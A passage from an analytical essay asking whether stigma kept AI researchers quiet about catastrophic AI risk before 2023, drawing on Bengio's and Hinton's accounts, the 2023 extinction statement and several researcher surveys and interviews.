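In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, Bengio explained that for most of a career that began in 1986, his results had seemed too far from human abilities to be dangerous. He read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument intellectually, but did not take in what it meant for his own work. He believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work quite differently from current systems, so researchers would struggle to design safety mechanisms for it in advance. He was glad that some people studied safety, but was content not to do so himself.

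ChatGPT changed his mind over the winter of 2022–23. He first looked for its failures, then found that it had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. His estimate of the time until human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

In this explanation, Bengio describes internal pressure and doesn't mention fear of colleagues. He writes that people want to think of their work as good and will brush aside the thought that it could be greatly destructive or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He says that he himself was "somehow looking the other way". He is therefore describing sincere disagreement helped along by self-interest, rather than a worry he was hiding, and an anonymous questionnaire in 2016 would probably have got the same answer from him as Radio-Canada did. If Krueger's count of the emails is right, he had already encountered the question.

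AI researchers' reliance on experiments may have led them to dismiss AI risk as unscientific even if no one had enforced a taboo. Krueger wrote in 2023 that no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system will kill everyone. Bengio separately observes that AI researchers are used to running many experiments before they draw a conclusion, and that this question calls for reasoning closer to the social sciences.

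Hinton gives a shorter explanation. Fortune (2023) quotes him telling CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports his old estimate as 30 to 50 years "or even longer". On either estimate, he thought there was plenty of time. In December 2024, he said he would do the same research again in the same circumstances, but wished he had thought about safety earlier (CKPG Today, *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*, 2024). His remarks suggest that he had not been suppressing a worry.

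Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak more freely. His ties to his employer had held him back, which is different from fear of other researchers. Those ties explain little of his earlier silence, because he changed his mind about AI risk only that year, and in March, while still at Google, he told CBS that AI was outpacing people's ability to control it.

### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

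On May 30, 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger says he initiated it. More than 350 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The organizers wrote in a preamble that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about AI's most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble the same day. Their aim suggests they believed they faced pluralistic ignorance. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, made a similar point to the New York Times. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quotes him calling the statement a "coming-out"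 for some industry leaders who had voiced concern only in private. He added that even people in AI wrongly thought there were only a handful of doomers.

Hendrycks was in a position to know because he had spoken to many signatories, but he was also promoting the statement and gave no numbers. The organizers wrote of a "growing" number of experts, so some signatories were presumably recent converts with no earlier concern to reveal. Bengio and Hinton certainly were. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the skeptical panel of 2009, also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. We can't tell from Selman's signature whether he had been understating his concern in 2015 or had since changed his mind. Russell and Legg had been arguing in public for years, so their signatures revealed nothing new.

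Executives also have reasons to keep quiet. A chief executive who says that the company's product might kill everyone may alarm investors and regulators, while a postdoc has to think about a supervisor and the next job. Legg was frank about the risks with people he might hire, so executives who were quiet in public were not always quiet within their companies. By May 2023 the incentives had changed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just asked the Senate to regulate AI, and joining a warning signed by rivals was much less risky than issuing one alone. Hendrycks's remark is decent evidence about some executives but weak evidence about academics.

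### Money and attention

Some critics think the people warning about extinction had too much influence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were silenced. In October 2023, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2023), called the fear that AI will wipe out humanity the "loudest perspective" in the debate. It attributed the reach of this view to a tech elite with "enormous power to shape the conversation", some of them inspired by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Schneier had signed the extinction statement himself. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has argued that those most vocal about existential risk did as much as anyone to accelerate the industry.

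AI safety work also had funding before 2023. The investor Peter Thiel was an early donor to the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, had co-founded in 2000. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk as key funders of the field. The Future of Life Institute opened its 2017 conference with a two-day workshop for its grant recipients. Slate Star Codex mentions attendees discussing their "lucrative grants" soon after applauding the talk on the taboo.

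This is a good reply to anyone who claims that the subject was ruinous to work on, but a weaker one to Krueger. Neither Schneier's blog nor the AI Now Institute was describing how students fared in university labs, and neither denied that colleagues had mocked them. Much of the money came from outside academic machine learning, and such funding doesn't necessarily make professors respect an idea. The press attention may even have made things worse, if Krueger is right that it was the coverage that annoyed his colleagues.

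### Ridicule without a documented career penalty

None of these recollections describes a researcher losing a job, a grant or a paper for voicing concern about AI risk. By 2023 Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge, and Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he then spent six months helping to establish the British government's AI Safety Institute. Bengio, his old opponent on the mailing list, thanks him in the acknowledgements of the 2023 essay. Jacob Steinhardt, who had signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student, had become an assistant professor at Berkeley.

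These accounts come from people who stayed, though. Students who dropped the subject after one bad conversation, or who never applied to a lab, had little reason to write about it, and hiring committees rarely explain why they rejected someone. The accounts also come mostly from people who were already worried about AI risk or later became so. They were looking back after events had moved in their favor, when it is easy to remember opponents as ruder or sillier than they were. Krueger's 2015 email and Alexander's conference notes were written at the time, so hindsight is less likely to have distorted them. In the email, Krueger, then a student, argues openly with his supervisor. Alexander's notes include a second-hand story about two people who were afraid to speak openly.

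## What surveys and interviews recorded before 2023

Researchers risk little by answering an anonymous questionnaire, so if stigma kept them from voicing concern about AI risk, surveys from the period should show more concern than public statements did. This comparison only works if both measured the same thing, and often they didn't. Bart Selman said publicly in 2015 that an AI takeover was possible but not much of a worry, and someone who privately gave it a one-in-twenty chance could have said the same.

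### Surveys of 2012 and 2016

In 2012 Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked AI researchers how human-level machine intelligence would eventually affect humanity. Scott Alexander reports on Slate Star Codex that respondents as a whole put an average of 18% on existential catastrophe, while those from a list of the top 100 AI researchers put only 8% on it and 60% on a good or extremely good outcome. The 8% is the better guide to mainstream opinion, because many of the other respondents came from conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI, which attract people who already take the subject seriously.

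Katja Grace and colleagues later ran a larger survey for AI Impacts, the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They wrote to 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences and got 352 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

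It is easy to read too much into that number. The form listed extinction as an option, and a person who thinks something very unlikely may write a small round number rather than zero. AI Impacts acknowledged that the result might be a "misuse of small probabilities". Respondents also had to assume that such machines would exist, so someone who thought them centuries away could still answer 5%.

Better evidence comes from a question that presented Stuart Russell's short version of the basic argument for AI risk. Of the respondents, 11% said this was not a real problem and another 19% said it was not an important one. The remaining 70% called it at least moderately important, including 5% who placed it among the most important problems in the field. When asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in AI, 63% said it was less valuable or much less valuable,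 and about 8% said it was more valuable.

So most of these researchers accepted the argument but thought the work could wait. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun had openly said much the same about timing at NeurIPS the year before. Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University, did so under his own name in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017). He expected machines to match human intelligence eventually, but thought this was very far off and saw little value in work on long-term AI risk.

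The 70% is still higher than a reader of the public debate would have guessed. AI Impacts wrote that it was hard to tell from voiced opinion alone whether supporters were "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg", and took the survey as confirming that support was widespread. However, respondents saw Russell's argument without LeCun's objection about ordinary safeguards, and people tend to agree with a reasonable argument they have just read. Alexander himself described the wording as "very normal-sounding and non-threatening".

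Nearly half (47%) also wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, while 11% wanted a lower one. Wanting more safety research didn't necessarily mean worrying about machines escaping control, because the survey's examples of such research included making algorithms easier for people to interpret.

Alexander noticed a gap between researchers accepting the argument and wanting to act on it. He compared it to agreeing that one ought to give away one's spare money but not doing so, because it would be a lot of work and "make me look really weird". Fear of looking weird would be stigma, or something close to it, but he said he didn't know whether this was the reason. He had already offered a simpler explanation, that researchers thought it was too early to do anything useful.

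The AI Impacts survey also asked researchers how far people's concerns about AI came from misunderstanding the research, and 74 respondents described the misunderstandings they had in mind. The most common answer, given by 13, was that people underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress. Seven mentioned the influence of fiction. Concerns about AI were often mocked in public as science fiction, but these researchers, answering in private, more often gave a technical objection.

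Many of the forecasts look improvised. When AI Impacts asked when machines would have an even chance of outperforming workers at every task, the median answer was 40 years. Other respondents considered particular jobs first and then estimated when machines could do every job, and their median was 90 years. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the second estimate should be no later than the first. People who had thought hard about the subject would probably have been less affected by the order of the questions.

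Respondents also misjudged how much they agreed with one another. Their forecasts varied enormously, yet more than half guessed that they differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher about when such machines would arrive. Pluralistic ignorance requires this kind of mistake about colleagues' views, but this one concerned timing, and AI Impacts did not report a similar comparison for danger.

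### Etzioni's single question

Oren Etzioni thought the press was paying too much attention to Bostrom, so in March 2016 he had the AAAI send an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows, whom it had honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey's one question, given in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.

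That September Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He argued that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who had worked on the AI Impacts survey, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. By his reasoning, Russell did not consider it one, and neither did Bostrom, who had written that the experts' median dates were probably too early. They added that Etzioni could just as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought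 superintelligence inevitable, and that his 25-year cutoff would also be a reason to ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's data could not support his headline, but their own figure somewhat overstated concern about catastrophe. They wrote that more than half of the respondents in Bostrom's top-100 group saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe. This combines two different outcomes, and an "on balance bad" future might involve nothing worse than unemployment and surveillance. On average, the group gave a 13% chance to an "on balance bad" outcome and 8% to an existential catastrophe.

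Etzioni responded on November 2. He apologized for printing the Trump comparison and said Bostrom had accepted a separate apology by email. He did not withdraw his conclusion, and he still called his data unique. He thought all three of them agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

The comparison of Bostrom to Trump shows real contempt, and it came from someone senior enough to be a Fellow of the AAAI. But that Fellow was not named, whereas Russell defended Bostrom under his own name. Etzioni's apology suggests that by late 2016 a prominent skeptic could not repeat such an insult without having to answer for it.

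### The same question in 2022

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, AI Impacts again asked machine-learning researchers about long-run outcomes. The median probability they gave an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. However, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share who put the probability at 50% or more had risen from 3% to 9%. Nearly half now put it at 10% or more.

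Greater tolerance among colleagues alone should have changed public statements more than anonymous answers, which should already have included concerns that researchers kept from their colleagues. The growth of the most worried group in the anonymous answers between 2016 and 2022 therefore suggests that some researchers changed their minds or that more worried people entered the field. Progress in AI is the obvious reason. A weaker taboo could have helped indirectly, by letting more researchers hear the argument for concern.

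Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering money (US$50 in the final round) and by leaving AI risk out of the invitation. It also added two questions that mentioned human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, to check whether respondents had used "extremely bad" to mean something milder. The median answers were 5% and 10%, and this twofold difference is a reason not to put much weight on any single figure.

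### Did researchers misjudge their colleagues?

None of these surveys could test for pluralistic ignorance about the danger of AI. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) came closer in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, which asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, for their own opinions and their guesses about what others in the field believed. The team had in mind cases such as a young researcher who avoids an important topic because the community doesn't seem to value it.

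In the NLP Community Metasurvey, run in May and June 2022, people in natural language processing (NLP) agreed or disagreed with 32 statements. For each one, they also guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree, choosing among five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The published results cover 327 researchers with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion.

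The method did uncover mistaken beliefs about colleagues. The largest was about scaling. Only 17% of researchers agreed that existing techniques with more data and computing power would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but the average guess was 47%. Researchers also underestimated how many of their colleagues wanted more insights from other disciplines, guessing 53% on average when the figure was 82%. And 67% thought most work in the field was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than they had guessed. Michael and colleagues suggested that critics of the field's standards might be less willing to speak up in public.

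On AGI, by contrast, NLP researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 guessed their peers' views fairly accurately. Asked whether understanding its potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, 58% agreed, and respondents expected a similar split among their peers. Their guesses were also close on whether recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI, which 57% believed. They knew that AGI divided the field, which counts against pluralistic ignorance about whether AGI mattered, at least among NLP researchers at this late date.

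The accurate average guess about the AGI statement is not strong evidence against the idea that worried researchers felt isolated. A respondent with no idea what colleagues think will probably choose the middle range, which is about right when opinion is split nearly in half. An accurate average can also hide large individual errors. On government regulation of NLP, 41% were in favour and the average guess was accurate, yet 31% of respondents had guessed that fewer than a fifth would be. Some worried researchers could likewise have underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them, while other people's overestimates kept the average accurate. The AGI statement also covered benefits, so respondents could agree with it without being worried.

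Respondents judged another statement closer to AI risk, that decisions made by AI or machine-learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. Some who disagreed said that the comparison to nuclear war was too strong and that they would have accepted milder wording. On many questions, Michael and colleagues point out large gaps between researchers' opinions and their guesses about colleagues' opinions, but they point out none on this one. This is weak evidence that researchers had a fair idea of how many colleagues agreed.

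That 36% agreed is notable in a field whose public figures had spent years joking about Terminators. The figure could include people who did not fear that AI would escape human control, because a faulty missile-warning system could also cause such a catastrophe. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) agreed more often, and Michael and colleagues thought this might reflect the harm that technology was already doing to those groups. Of all respondents, 23% both agreed with the statement and expected NLP's future effect on the world to be good, which is hard to reconcile with Russell's picture of two opposed camps.

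Many respondents also expected an "NLP winter," in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak. Thirty percent expected one within 10 years, and 62% within 30 years. If researchers kept quiet about AI risk to protect their funding, they had to believe that the funding could collapse, and evidently many did. But some may have expected a winter because a few rich companies would take over the research, or because NLP would merge into the rest of AI. Nobody asked them whether the prospect of a winter made them careful about what they said.

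The sample leaned towards academics, Americans and users of Twitter, where 37% of respondents had heard about the survey. Researchers also argued about AGI publicly on Twitter, and people who followed those arguments were probably more likely than most to guess that the field was divided.

### Gates's interviews

It is easier to tell a considered opinion from one invented on the spot in a conversation than in a questionnaire. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, held 97 interviews with AI researchers. Most of the interviewees had recently had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Gates (2022) described 86 of the interviews in a talk that June. They lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI.

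About 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety. Only 39% (41% with the other 11 interviews included) had heard of AI alignment, the usual name for the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue what people intend. The 76% figure overstates how many knew about AI risk, since "AI safety" can also mean stopping a factory robot from injuring someone. Most interviewees had not thought about what the world would look like in 50 years. Gates was not surprised, because researchers have no incentive to think that far ahead.

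After reading the first 11 interviews in Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), one commenter thought many researchers knew the arguments about AI risk well. Gates replied that five of the 11 had, unusually, been picked because their opinions on safety seemed especially useful, and that these five had thought about alignment far more than most.

Gates then put the basic argument to the interviewees, who were split. Those who disagreed said that engineers would test such systems first, that nobody would give a machine an objective like that, or that people could physically stop it. Many were tired of hearing about the Terminator. Russell had collected the same objections from public debate. The interviewees made them in private to a sympathetic listener, so there is little reason to think they were hiding a worry.

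Thirty of the 97 interviewees had never heard of alignment but accepted the argument for it when they heard it. Of the 58 people Gates asked, 24 said they had changed their mind about something during the conversation. When Gates wrote to the interviewees five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Many of them had therefore probably been silent earlier because they had never seriously considered the question.

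The figures probably exaggerate how open researchers were. Gates recalled that the response rate for the conference sample was usually below 5%, which favoured "friendly, sociable people" with time to talk. Gates was also part of the alignment community and argued back when interviewees disagreed, so some may have conceded a point out of politeness. Gates also tended not to ask frustrated interviewees whether they had changed their minds.

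The interview questions about colleagues concerned what they believed and how those beliefs ought to change. David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, was one of two interviewees who let Gates publish their transcripts under their own names. He had spent hundreds of hours on AI safety research. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), he said that his colleagues had certainly heard of AI safety and that it was "definitely entering the mainstream". He thought some people stayed out of the field because it was "so obscure right now". He expected it to become high-status eventually and regretted this, because he thought fields were at their best just before that happened.

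Duvenaud had also abandoned some safety papers halfway because the results had come to seem too obvious to publish, and he was a little ashamed of it. Each time, someone else then wrote much the same paper and made a useful contribution with it. To outsiders, he would have looked like another researcher with nothing to say about the subject. Another interviewee had tried long-term safety work and found it depressing without a community of people doing the same. Such isolation might result from stigma, or simply from how few people worked on the problem.

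Nobody seems to have asked researchers directly whether they had ever kept a worry about AI to themselves for fear of what colleagues would think. Etzioni asked only about dates. None of the 32 statements in the NLP survey address the subject, nor do the questions AI Impacts describes from 2016. Gates's questions about colleagues came closest, but an interviewee would have had to mention the fear unprompted.
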